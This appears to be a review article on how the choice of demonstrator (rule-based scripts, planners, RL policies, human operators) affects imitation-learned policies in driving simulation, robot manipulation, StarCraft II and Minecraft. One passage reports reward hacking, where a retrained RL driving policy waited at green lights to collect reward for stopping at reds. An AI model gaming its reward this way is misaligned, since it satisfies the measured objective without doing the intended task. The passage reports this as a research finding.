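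The likely reason is that the pedestrian is visible by the time of the later braking. In the original recordings, the student had to learn to brake from images in which the pedestrian hardly appeared.

Late braking by the demonstrator may also widen the range of situations in the training data. In one night-time crash, the pedestrian was barely visible until the headlights reached them. PDM-Lite would have braked earlier, so the student had probably never trained on being that close to a pedestrian at that speed.

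A demonstrator can still be careful around parked cars if the cars themselves prompt its caution. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a script that slows to 4 m/s before it reaches an object hiding a pedestrian. The script holds that speed until half a second after the pedestrian comes into view, then brakes at up to 8 m/s². The car travels 2 m during the delay and can stop in another 1 m. The script approaches in exactly the same way in a paired control scenario, so the student can learn to slow down for the obstruction but has no hidden knowledge to imitate.

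### LEAD's changes to the demonstrator

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) revised PDM-Lite more thoroughly, looking for places where its driving depended on information the student lacked. They called the new demonstrator LEAD, for Learner-Expert Asymmetry in Driving.

LEAD ignores road users that the student cannot see because they are outside the camera's view or hidden by darkness or bad weather. It also ignores traffic lights outside the camera's view. The student isn't told the speed limit and only sometimes sees a sign, so LEAD drives no faster than the typical speed of nearby traffic, even where the limit is higher.

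PDM-Lite brakes for another vehicle when it predicts a collision. LEAD also brakes when a visible hazard is close, so the correct action depends less on the hazard's exact speed.

At night and in heavy rain, LEAD slows down. PDM-Lite ignores the weather, because the simulator's data are just as precise in the dark.

LEAD treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it has to turn across their path at a junction without a protected signal. In the left-turn example, it might wait for a car 25 m away as well as one 18 m away, and turn only when the gap is large enough that a moderate misjudgement would not matter.

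Ignoring hidden road users takes information away from the demonstrator. The wider margins leave LEAD with exact measurements but make it drive like a careful driver who lacks them.

### The controlled comparison

Nguyen and colleagues then trained the same student, a camera-and-lidar network called TransFuser++, on recordings from each demonstrator. The two data sets were the same size and covered the same places. These are the driving scores, with the students' averaged over three training runs:

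| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student of PDM-Lite | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Student of LEAD | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| PDM-Lite itself | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The 11.5-point gain on Longest6 v2 is large compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 4.4 and 1.5). The gain on Bench2Drive is smaller, as one would expect from short routes with a single hazard.

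This is strong evidence that the demonstrations caused the improvement, but the demonstrators drove differently despite their equal scores. On Longest6 v2, LEAD completed 93% of the distance and PDM-Lite 100%, so LEAD must have lost less of its score to infractions. LEAD also completed more Bench2Drive routes without any infraction (96.6% against 92.3%). Part of the student's gain may come from copying a somewhat safer driver, rather than one that is easier to copy. The changes were tested only together, so we don't know which mattered most.

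Another student shows roughly how much perception matters overall. Jaeger and colleagues trained a network called PlanT to imitate PDM-Lite using the true outlines of surrounding objects instead of images. It scored about 62 on Longest6 v2, 40 points more than TransFuser++, so PDM-Lite is a good demonstrator for a student that sees roughly what PDM-Lite sees. Accurate perception would help under any demonstrator, however, so the 40-point lead does not measure the harm done by unsuitable demonstrations.

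### Improvements to the student

LEAD's best published student scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive, but most of that improvement came after the comparison above. PDM-Lite and LEAD follow a detailed route, whereas TransFuser++ received only the next point on it, which could be up to 200 m away. If that point was in the neighbouring lane, the student sometimes steered straight for it, ignoring obstacles.

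Nguyen and colleagues removed from the student a small recurrent network that had let the route point dominate the steering, and the score on Longest6 v2 rose from 34.05 to 40.70. Supplying three route points raised it to 42.13. On Bench2Drive, the same two changes raised the score from 84.94 to 87.26 and then to 89.29. The remaining gains came from more data, extra sensors and a larger image network. All of these students trained on LEAD's recordings, so the results don't show how much the same changes would have helped a student trained on PDM-Lite's.

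### A worse driver that trains a better student

In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) found a case where the weaker driver produced the better student. They started with SimLingo, a camera-based policy trained on PDM-Lite's recordings. Collisions caused about 80% of SimLingo's failures on Bench2Drive, but the recordings contained few near-collisions for it to learn from.

DAgger should help with this, but when Zhong and colleagues simulated PDM-Lite's instructions for the moments before SimLingo's crashes, about 30% of them still led to a collision. PDM-Lite mostly responds to danger by braking along its planned path, which doesn't help when the car needs to swerve.

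Their own demonstrator could swerve, and it considered only road users within the student's field of view. It scored 55 on Longest6 v2, well below PDM-Lite's 73. Yet its student completed 73.5% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 66.7% for a student trained by DAgger with PDM-Lite. The two training setups also differed in when the demonstrator took over from the student. Removing only the field-of-view restriction lowered success to 69.9%. That is a difference of about eight routes out of 220, and some of it could be chance. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats how well a demonstrator drives and how easily a student can learn from it as separate properties.

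### A demonstrator trained by reinforcement learning

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, compared a rule-based demonstrator with one trained by reinforcement learning, called Roach. Roach's input is a top-down picture of the road drawn from the simulator's true state, so it has privileged information too. The rule-based demonstrator was CARLA's Autopilot, which is older than PDM-Lite. Zhang and colleagues trained a camera-based student on each with the same DAgger procedure, then tested both in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather:

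| Driver | Driving score | Route completed | Average penalty factor | Red lights run per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 79 | 98% | 0.80 | 1.93 |
| Student of Autopilot | 43 | 62% | 0.77 | 3.33 |
| Roach | 96 | 100% | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Student of Roach | 66 | 84% | 0.76 | 1.40 |

Autopilot ran red lights because it was too cautious and waited so long at junctions that it missed the green light. Its student appears to have inherited this fault, running more than twice as many red lights as Roach's student.

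However, Roach's student scored 23 points higher because it completed more of the route, not because of red lights. The two students' penalty factors were almost equal because Roach's student hit more vehicles and other objects, though those counts varied a lot. Autopilot's student kept getting stuck, which Zhang and colleagues trace to puddle reflections that CARLA rendered incorrectly. They credit Roach's more natural driving with reducing the problem, but the experiment doesn't show why it would.

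The score rose further, to 88, when the student also learned to match Roach's action probabilities and internal features, and received the navigation command as an extra input. Roach's driving did not change, so the gain came from the richer labels and the student's extra input.

A demonstrator trained by reinforcement learning can also pick up faults from its reward. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach on a newer version of CARLA, it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. It received reward for standing still at red lights, and CARLA's red lights are long and its green lights short, so it could collect easy reward by waiting for the next red. This is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on its reward without doing the intended task. In many training runs the policy stopped waiting at green lights, but the final policy still slowed down as it approached them. A student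 trained on recordings of such a policy would learn to do the same.

Learned demonstrators do not always drive better than rule-based ones. On Longest6 v2, the retrained Roach scored 22, while the rule-based PDM-Lite scored 73. A policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained with a simpler reward, based on progress along the route, scored 64.

### Human drivers and poorer perception

Human driving can create an imitation gap as well. A person who can see far ahead in clear weather has no reason to slow down, but a student that drives at the same speed in fog will be going too fast for what it can see.

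Grislain and colleagues tested this with IGDrivSim, a benchmark that replays nine-second clips of real traffic. Their students imitated the human driver in each clip, but with a restricted view or added noise. Some trained by cloning alone. Others combined cloning with reinforcement learning that penalised collisions and leaving the road. This is how often each went wrong in new clips:

| What the student perceives | Collisions: cloning | Collisions: with penalty | Off the road: cloning | Off the road: with penalty |
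|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Everything, with noise in its own position | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Only what is within 6 m | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Only what is within 4 m | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Only a 120-degree cone, 4 m long | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Poorer perception harmed the clones surprisingly little. Restricting their view to 4 m, about the length of a car, raised the collision rate by only two or three percentage points. Clones that could see 6 m even left the road less often than those that saw everything.

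Grislain and colleagues rely more on the benefit of the penalty, which they take as a sign that cloning alone had missed a better policy. The penalty helped even the student with the full recording, and they suggest that this student has an imitation gap too, since human drivers also use cues such as the sound of a horn. But reinforcement learning also lets a student practise in situations that its own mistakes create, which could help even if there were no imitation gap.

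The students trained with the penalty braked hard when a road edge or another vehicle came into view. The human drivers had seen these hazards earlier and braked smoothly, so their recordings contained little of the abrupt braking that a student with a 4 m view needs.

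## Robot arms: human operators, scripts and motion planners

Many of the driving students went wrong because their demonstrators could see more than they could. Experiments with robot arms can avoid that problem by giving the student and the demonstrator the same information. In *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained students on demonstrations from two motion planners, programs that work out how a robot should move. The planners and students all received the exact positions of the robot's joints and the object. The students still differed greatly, because one planner behaved much more consistently than the other.

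Two robot arms had to turn a 60 cm wide cylinder by 180 degrees and bring it to a fixed position. Their joints reach their limits partway through the turn, so the arms have to let go and take hold again. The task is also hard for a person to demonstrate, because it uses the whole length of the arms and the usual remote controls track only the robot's hands.

### A planner that wanders and one that doesn't

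The first planner builds a rapidly exploring random tree, a standard tool in motion planning. The tree is a growing set of positions that the planner knows how to reach, joined by the movements between them. It begins with the starting position, and the planner then repeats these steps:

1. Choose at random whether to try a new grasp or a new movement.
2. For a new grasp, take a random position already in the tree and add a version of it in which the arms hold the cylinder differently.
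3. For a new movement, pick a random place and angle for the cylinder as a temporary subgoal. Find the nearest position in the tree, calculate a push that brings the cylinder closer to the subgoal, and add the result.
4. Once the tree reaches the real goal, stop and return the shortest path through it.

Random subgoals help the planner get around obstacles that block the direct way. However, the planner aimed every movement in the finished path at some random subgoal, so even the shortest path through the tree wanders and sometimes takes the cylinder away from the goal. The regrasps are also haphazard. When Zhu and colleagues divided the demonstrations into 25 time intervals, the chance of a regrasp was close to 50% in most intervals.

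The second planner is greedy. It has no subgoals, always pushes the cylinder towards the real goal, and regrasps only when a joint reaches its limit. It still picks each new grasp at random.

Zhu and colleagues trained the same kind of diffusion policy on each planner's demonstrations, with the same settings, and tested it from 100 random starting positions:

| Number of demonstrations | Student of the random tree | Student of the greedy planner |
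|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

A hundred greedy demonstrations were worth more than 5,000 from the random tree, even though the random tree covered slightly more states. (The fall from 88% to 84% is small enough to be chance.)

The greedy planner's paths were both more direct and more consistent. Zhu and colleagues did not test a planner that took the same detour every time, which would have separated the two effects, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from consistency alone.

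### Why the extra coverage didn't help

Belkhale and colleagues proved a bound that shows how coverage and consistency trade off:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_{\text{student}}, \rho_{\text{demonstrator}}) \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,d_t$$

The left side measures how much the situations the student visits over a task of H steps differ from the demonstrator's. It uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. On the right, d_t is the average KL divergence between the student's and the demonstrator's action probabilities in the situations the student reaches at step t. The factor H−t gives early disagreements more weight because they can affect more steps. In a task of 100 steps, a disagreement at the first step counts 100 times as much as one at the last.

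Better coverage lowers d_t in situations the student would otherwise not have trained on, while inconsistent actions raise it. The random tree's demonstrations had slightly better coverage than the greedy planner's but were much less consistent. The student trained on the greedy planner's demonstrations probably seldom strayed far enough to need the extra coverage.

Coverage also gets more expensive as situations take more numbers to describe. Suppose random disturbances spread out the results of an action, and a new result counts as covered if it is close to a recorded one in every dimension. If the chance of being close in one dimension is p, the chance of being close in all d dimensions is p^d. With N recorded results, Belkhale and colleagues give the chance that at least one is close enough as

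$$1-(1-p^d)^N$$

With p = 0.52, ten recordings give a 96% chance in two dimensions but about 1.4% in ten dimensions. Even 1,000 recordings give a 76% chance in ten dimensions. These figures are too high, because the formula treats the N comparisons as independent when they all involve the same new result.

### Faults in the students of consistent planners

The cylinder only slides and turns on a plane, but Zhu and colleagues also trained a robot hand with 16 joints to turn a cube to a requested orientation. Other groups train such hands by reinforcement learning, which gives less direct control over how consistent the demonstrations are. The greedy planner gets stuck on this task, so Zhu and colleagues used a roadmap planner. It uses 24 standard cube orientations, a fixed set of grasps and three ready-made turning movements to find the shortest route from one orientation to another. The resulting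 demonstrations are consistent but contain few unusual positions.

On the real hand, the student succeeded in 15 of 24 trials, both with easier goals and with arbitrary ones. It failed most often because the cube landed in a position missing from the data and the student could not recover. DAgger, the obvious remedy, would need the planner to label such positions with correct actions, but the planner could not find a solution from arbitrary positions either.

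The policy trained on the greedy planner's demonstrations sometimes switched back and forth between turning the cylinder clockwise and anticlockwise, so it took longer than necessary. A half-turn is equally long in both directions, and a diffusion policy generates each stretch of movement from fresh random noise, so it can turn the cylinder one way and then the other a few seconds later. This can happen even if each demonstration turns the cylinder steadily in one direction.

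### The same tasks with a script and with a person

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared human and scripted demonstrations on two simulated tasks: passing a cube from one arm to the other, and fitting a peg into a socket in mid-air. The policy, ACT, predicts the next 100 positions of both arms at once, about two seconds of movement. Each task had 50 successful demonstrations from a script and 50 from a person, who steered the simulated arms by moving a pair of smaller real ones.

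ACT did considerably better with the scripted data, and so did the four older methods that they tested, though some of those barely worked at all. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, trained ACT again with the original code and also found a gap, but of a different size:

| Task | Script (Zhao) | Person (Zhao) | Script (Kang) | Person (Kang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the cube | 86% | 50% | 88% | 79% |
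| Insert the peg | 32% | 20% | 50% | 17% |

Zhao and colleagues identify the variability of human movement as a problem for imitation learning. Even a single operator hands an object over at a different point in the air each time, because nothing marks where the handover should happen. ACT's loss pushes its predictions towards the median of the demonstrated positions, and when demonstrations disagree, these medians can combine into a movement that appears in none of them.

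ACT has a component meant to handle this. During training, an encoder network compresses the demonstrated movement into a short code, meant to capture how the operator did the task that time. The policy receives this code along with the camera images. At test time there is no demonstration to encode, so the code is set to zero. Zhao and colleagues reported that removing this component made little difference with scripted data but cut average success from 35.3% to 2% with human data.

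Kang could not reproduce that result, which had looked like strong evidence that human demonstrations need special treatment. Over ten pairs of training runs on the original human data, the success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder than without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.0 points lower to 13.6 points higher, so a modest effect in either direction is possible, but a drop of 33 points is not plausible in this setting. Kang also found that which policy scored higher could depend on how long the policies were trained and which saved version was tested. The cause of the original drop is still unknown.

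The training loss helps explain why the encoder makes so little difference. It includes a penalty of 10 for each nat of information in the code (a nat is about 1.4 bits), while the average error in predicting the movement is only about 0.09. Even a hundredth of a nat would therefore add 0.1 to the loss, more than perfect prediction could reduce it. In Kang's tests, the code carried almost no useful information, and replacing it with random noise during training made no clear difference to success.

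Even without the encoder, Kang's student policies succeeded more often on both tasks when trained on scripted demonstrations than when trained on human ones.

### Skilled and unskilled operators

Human operators also differ in skill. *Robomimic*, a collection of robot-arm data sets released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), includes recordings from six operators. According to a summary by Stanford AI Lab, two were labelled better, two okay and two worse, and each operator recorded 50 demonstrations per task. A separate data set has 200 demonstrations from one proficient operator.

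Belkhale and colleagues trained clones on each group's recordings of two tasks, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg:

| Operators | Demonstrations | Can: student's success | Can: average steps | Nut: student's success | Nut: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient | 200 | 96% | 115 | 58% | 150 |
| Better | 100 | 56% | 140 | 36% | 190 |
| Okay | 100 | 40% | 180 | 12% | 250 |
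| Worse | 100 | 22% | 300 | 2% | 350 |

Policies trained on the proficient operator's demonstrations had twice as much data, so only the other three groups can be compared fairly. Among these, success falls steadily as operator skill falls, but it is hard to say which part of skill matters. Less skilled operators took longer, which gives errors more time to compound. Action variance, the measure of consistency, does not follow the same order. On the nut task, it was lowest of the three for the worst group and highest for the okay group. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the measure misses something. The worst operators picked up the nut by different parts instead of by its handle, and variance measured one step at a time may not capture that difference.

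A student trained on poor demonstrations can still perform well. In the Stanford summary, a recurrent network trained on all 300 of the six operators' demonstrations of the can task reached 100% success. It had more data than the clones in the table, and it also had memory, which helps because a person's next action depends partly on what they have just done. Some of that dependence looks like noise to a student that sees only the present moment. Adding memory improved success on the nut task by about 25 percentage points with the six operators' data, but only about 5 with the proficient operator's.

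In *Demonstration Sidetracks*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied beginners by asking 40 passers-by in a university building to steer a robot arm with a game controller, pick up a jar of toppings and pour it over ice cream. Of the 40, 33 succeeded, but pauses, mistakes, exploratory movements and back-and-forth alignment took up about 48% of the recorded time. These behaviors clustered around changes from one part of the task to the next, and alignment mostly happened near the jars and the cup. In about 75% of time steps, people used only one button or joystick.

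### Testing algorithms on artificial demonstrations

Researchers often simulate imperfect people by adding random noise to a program's actions. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that this noise imitates people poorly and can lead researchers to choose the wrong algorithm. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices. They studied adversarial imitation, in which the student learns to fool a second network trained to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that algorithms tested only on artificial data may perform badly on human data.

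The robomimic study also tested offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to learn from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything new. On machine-generated recordings of a lifting task, an offline method called BCQ succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for behaviour cloning. On the six operators' recordings of the can task, BCQ reached only 62.7%, while the recurrent clone reached 100%. The tasks and the cloning networks differ between these comparisons, so they don't isolate the effect of the data's source. Still, anyone who had tested only the machine-generated recordings would probably have chosen BCQ.

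### Trying again after a missed grasp

Most of the tests above reward a student policy for moving cleanly, which suits demonstrations from a consistent script, but recovering from mistakes is a different skill. In *Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning*, Long, Wei and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated surgical robot that has to pick up a needle and carry it to a target. They collected 100 successful demonstrations from each of three sources: medical students trained in robotic surgery, engineering students with some practice, and a script that moves in straight lines. The three sets had similar average durations and distances travelled.

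Each student began by cloning the demonstrations and then continued with reinforcement learning, while an extra term in the loss kept it close to them. Success, averaged over four training runs, was as follows:

| Source of demonstrations | After 50 rounds of training | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 43.2% | 93.2% |
| Engineering students | 66.3% | 86.7% |
| Medical students | 89.7% | 99.3% |

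In videos from round 50, Long and colleagues saw that after a missed grasp, the policies trained on human demonstrations could try again and pick up the needle, while the policy trained on the script could not.

The human recordings may have contained second attempts, but Long and colleagues don't report counting any. Long recoveries can't have been common, because the human demonstrations averaged 113 and 117 steps, only slightly more than the script's 109. People may instead have approached the needle from more positions, which would also help a policy that had just missed it. The script's disadvantage was temporary. By round 100, the policy trained on the script had overtaken the one trained on the engineering students' demonstrations, presumably because reinforcement learning gave it practice with its own mistakes.

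### Adding recovery to scripted demonstrations

Deliberately disturbing the demonstrator is one way to collect examples of recovery from errors, but Zhao and colleagues avoided it because an error of a few millimetres can ruin a delicate task.

*EXPERTGEN* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to improve a policy cloned from a script. A language model writes the script from a library of ready-made skills, and a diffusion policy learns from 1,000 demonstrations that the script produces. The policy's movements depend on its starting noise, so Xu and colleagues freeze the policy and train a second network to choose the noise, with a reward only for success. The robot can therefore discover better combinations of movements, while each movement remains similar to those in the demonstrations. This also discourages the jerky movements that reinforcement learning can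 otherwise produce.

They then tested the policies in simulation while random forces pushed the arm:

| Task | Clone of the script | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 1.9% | 56.6% |
| Open a drawer | 58.0% | 99.7% |
| Push a pear to the centre | 15.8% | 38.7% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped, although the refined policy's training had included disturbances, so the test partly resembled its training. The pushes still seriously harmed its performance on two of the tasks. Without disturbances, it lifted the banana almost every time.

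The improvement carried over to policies trained on the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues trained camera-based student policies on 20,000 simulated demonstrations from either the script or the refined policy, using the same network and visual variations. On a real robot, students trained on the refined policy's demonstrations opened a drawer in 65% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained on the script's. Both groups lifted a banana in 80% of trials. This is a fairly clean comparison of demonstrators, but the refined policy was also far better at the tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its ability to recover.

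Even small changes to a script can help. To demonstrate fitting parts together, Xu and colleagues recorded a script pulling them apart and played the recordings backwards. When the script also moved the part slightly sideways as it came out, the reversed demonstrations approached the hole from more positions, and clones trained on them succeeded more often.

Human recordings may still be a better starting point. To teach a robot arm to stack a banana on a can, Xu and colleagues recorded six human demonstrations and used software to adapt them into 1,000. Both the cloned policy and the refined policy did much better with these than with scripted demonstrations.

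### Keeping the shape of a human movement

Software that generates more demonstrations from human ones can also lose useful parts of the originals. Many such programs keep only a few key positions from a recording and let a planner fill in the movement between them. That is fine for putting a cup on a shelf, but not for wiping up a spill, where the result depends on the path the arm takes.

Akash and Begum (2026), in *A Principled Approach for Creating High-fidelity Synthetic Demonstrations for Imitation Learning*, describe a method called Follow-the-Expert that keeps the shape and timing of the original. It represents each part of the human's movement with an equation like that of a damped spring:

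$$\tau \dot{v} = \alpha\big(\beta(g-y)-v\big)+f(s)$$

Here y is the position of the robot's hand, v its velocity and g the goal, while τ, α and β are constants. The first term on the right pulls the hand smoothly towards the goal. The second, f(s), is a push learned from the recording, which reproduces the curves of the human's movement. The variable s shrinks towards zero over time, so the push fades and the hand settles at the goal. To make a new demonstration, the program moves the goal and keeps the learned pattern of pushes.

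Starting from one human demonstration per task, Akash and Begum generated 256 more with each of three methods and trained the same type of diffusion policy on each set. They tested every policy 40 times on a real robot:

| Task | Planner between key positions | Path optimisation | Follow-the-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 12.5% | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| Push a box, then pick it up and place it | 2.5% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
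| Write the letter A | 0% | 5.0% | 62.5% |

The planner searched for any workable path between key positions, and its students' movements strayed further from the human's than those of the Follow-the-Expert students. A path that passes through the right points in the wrong shape doesn't write an A, however well the student copies it. The random tree had a different problem, since its demonstrations did turn the cylinder but were hard to learn from.

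Akash and Begum chose tasks in which the path matters, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary pick-and-place tasks. Follow-the-Expert also teaches a policy little about recovering from errors, because every demonstration it generates is a variation on one successful movement.

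## Reinforcement learning that starts from demonstrations: StarCraft, Minecraft and robot hands

Several of the students so far improved once they trained on reward as well as demonstrations. Reinforcement learning weakens habits that don't increase reward, so enough of it could in principle erase everything a policy inherited from its demonstrator. But a policy can't learn that an action increases reward unless it sometimes takes that action, and the demonstrations strongly influence which actions it takes.

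The usual name for the combination is reinforcement learning from demonstrations. Pshikhachev, Egorov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations*, sort its methods by where the demonstrations enter:

- **Starting point.** The policy begins as a clone of the demonstrator and then trains on reward.
- **Permanent examples.** The demonstrations stay in the replay memory, the store of past experience that the policy learns from, next to its own attempts.
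- **Anchor.** The training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the demonstrator, so the policy has to trade reward against resemblance.

Many systems use more than one of these.

### Permanent examples in Atari games

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, which trains a network to estimate Q(s,a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. As it plays, new experience overwrites its old experience in memory, but never the demonstrations.

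Keeping the demonstrations isn't enough by itself. A demonstration contains one action per situation, so the network's estimates for all the other actions are guesses, and some of them will be too high. DQfD therefore adds a loss that holds the other actions down:

$$J_E = \max_a\,[\,Q(s,a) + m(a)\,] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the demonstrator's action has an estimate of 2.0 and an untried action has 2.5, the loss is 2.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 1.3. The loss reaches zero only when the estimate for the demonstrator's action is at least 0.8 higher than the estimate for every other action. DQfD applies this loss to the demonstrations throughout training, but never to the agent's own experience.

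Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using three to twelve episodes of human play per game. Pure cloning did worse than the human player in every game. DQfD beat the player's best episode in 14 games, including *Breakout* and *Pong*. In those two, the player was much worse than an agent trained on reward alone, so there was little skill to inherit from the demonstrations.

The demonstrations mattered more in games where reward is hard to find. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall* and *Private Eye*, DQfD scored higher than any earlier deep reinforcement learning agent but did not beat the best demonstration in any of them. DQfD chooses which experiences to learn from partly by how wrong its estimates for them are, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall* it used the demonstrations more often as training went on. Hester and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations became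 useful again each time the agent reached a new screen.

### How an anchor weighs reward against habit

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes the usual anchor, a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy derived from demonstrations. Its effect is easiest to see for a single decision. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the clone takes action a, and π(a) the new probability. Training maximises

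$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence from the clone. The number λ sets the price of departing from it. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(a) must equal the same constant c for every action:

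$$Q(a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \lambda = c$$

Solving for π(a), and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

The new probability is proportional to the clone's probability times exp(Q/λ). Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and another 0.8, but the demonstrator preferred the worse one, so the clone takes the better action only 10% of the time:

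| λ | Probability of the better action |
|---|---|
| Clone, before reinforcement learning | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% |

At λ = 0.1, the policy still makes the worse choice more than half the time, even though it has the right values for both. The effect of a difference in value depends only on its size divided by λ, so a difference of 2 at λ = 1 has the same effect as a difference of 0.2 at λ = 0.1. An anchored policy therefore tends to keep the demonstrator's habits that lose little value and drop those that lose a lot.

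If π₀(a) is zero, then π(a) is zero too, however good the action is, so actions missing from the demonstrations can still be missing after reinforcement learning. Neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. If the clone takes the better action once in a million times, even λ = 0.02 raises that action's probability to only about 2%.

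(The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters here. With the order reversed, the formula changes and no longer rules out an action that the clone never takes.)

The calculation also favors the policy by assuming that the values are already known. In a real task, the policy has to learn them by trying the actions.

### AlphaStar and human replays

In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, two players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time. Each step offers roughly 10²⁶ possible choices, and a game can involve thousands of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that began by cloning human play from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting clone was rated above 84%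 of ranked human players.

AlphaStar then trained by playing other versions of itself, with a reward for winning. The human games still influenced this training in two ways. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the clone, and some of AlphaStar's agents received extra reward for following a strategy from a randomly chosen human game, such as the order in which the player built the first 20 buildings and units. The final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

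Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data contributed in a smaller experiment, on one map and with less training. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where an agent that never acts has 0:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with an anchor | 1,400 |
| The same, with an anchor and human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

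The agent without human data rated below the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which rated 418. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning without an anchor added only 84 points to the clone's rating, enough to win about 62% of games against the clone by the Elo formula. Adding the anchor raised the rating by another 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the unanchored agent.

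A penalty on change helps a policy improve by keeping it from abandoning options before it learns to use them well. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that already fights well with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more games, so reinforcement learning teaches it to stop building aircraft long before it could learn to fly them well.

AlphaStar also seems to have retained some human restraint. Its interface let it select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, and aim more precisely at places outside the camera's view. It didn't seem to exploit either ability, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human data. That is plausible, but they don't report checking whether an agent trained without human data would have exploited these abilities.

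*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents for playing StarCraft II* (2021) provides similar but weaker evidence. It compared three ways of stabilising a smaller agent. The agent without a KL penalty developed the strangest strategy, presumably because it lacked the penalty, but with only three agents this could easily be chance. Researchers have since also used human anchors in the board game Diplomacy, where an agent has to cooperate with people.

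These experiments show that human data helped a great deal, but because none of them replaced the human players with another demonstrator, they don't show which of the final policy's habits came from people. *PIRLNav* is more informative because it applied the same reinforcement learning to policies trained on three different demonstrators and still found a large gap between them.

### Minecraft and the skills a clone almost never uses

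A Minecraft player starts with nothing, chops wood, crafts tools from it, and uses those tools to reach better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to do this with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls at 20 actions per second. Collecting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, even when the player is already facing a tree. A policy that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

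The demonstrations came from about 70,000 hours of online video. Videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software logged their inputs. They used just under 2,000 hours of this data to train a network to infer the actions in a video. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the network can use the frames after the action as well as those before it. They labelled the online videos with this network, then trained a policy to imitate the players.

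The clone was a weak player. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Reinforcement learning then gave it 10 minutes per episode to work towards a diamond pickaxe, with a reward for each item along the way. This is how far policies got from different starting points:

| Starting point | Anchor to the clone? | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | No clone | Almost no reward, and no reliable way of collecting logs |
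| Clone of all the videos | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Clone with extra training on early-game videos | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Clone with extra training on early-game videos | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The best policy made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, compared with 57% for people given the same goal. It found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 15% for people, but people got a diamond pickaxe more often, in 12% of episodes.

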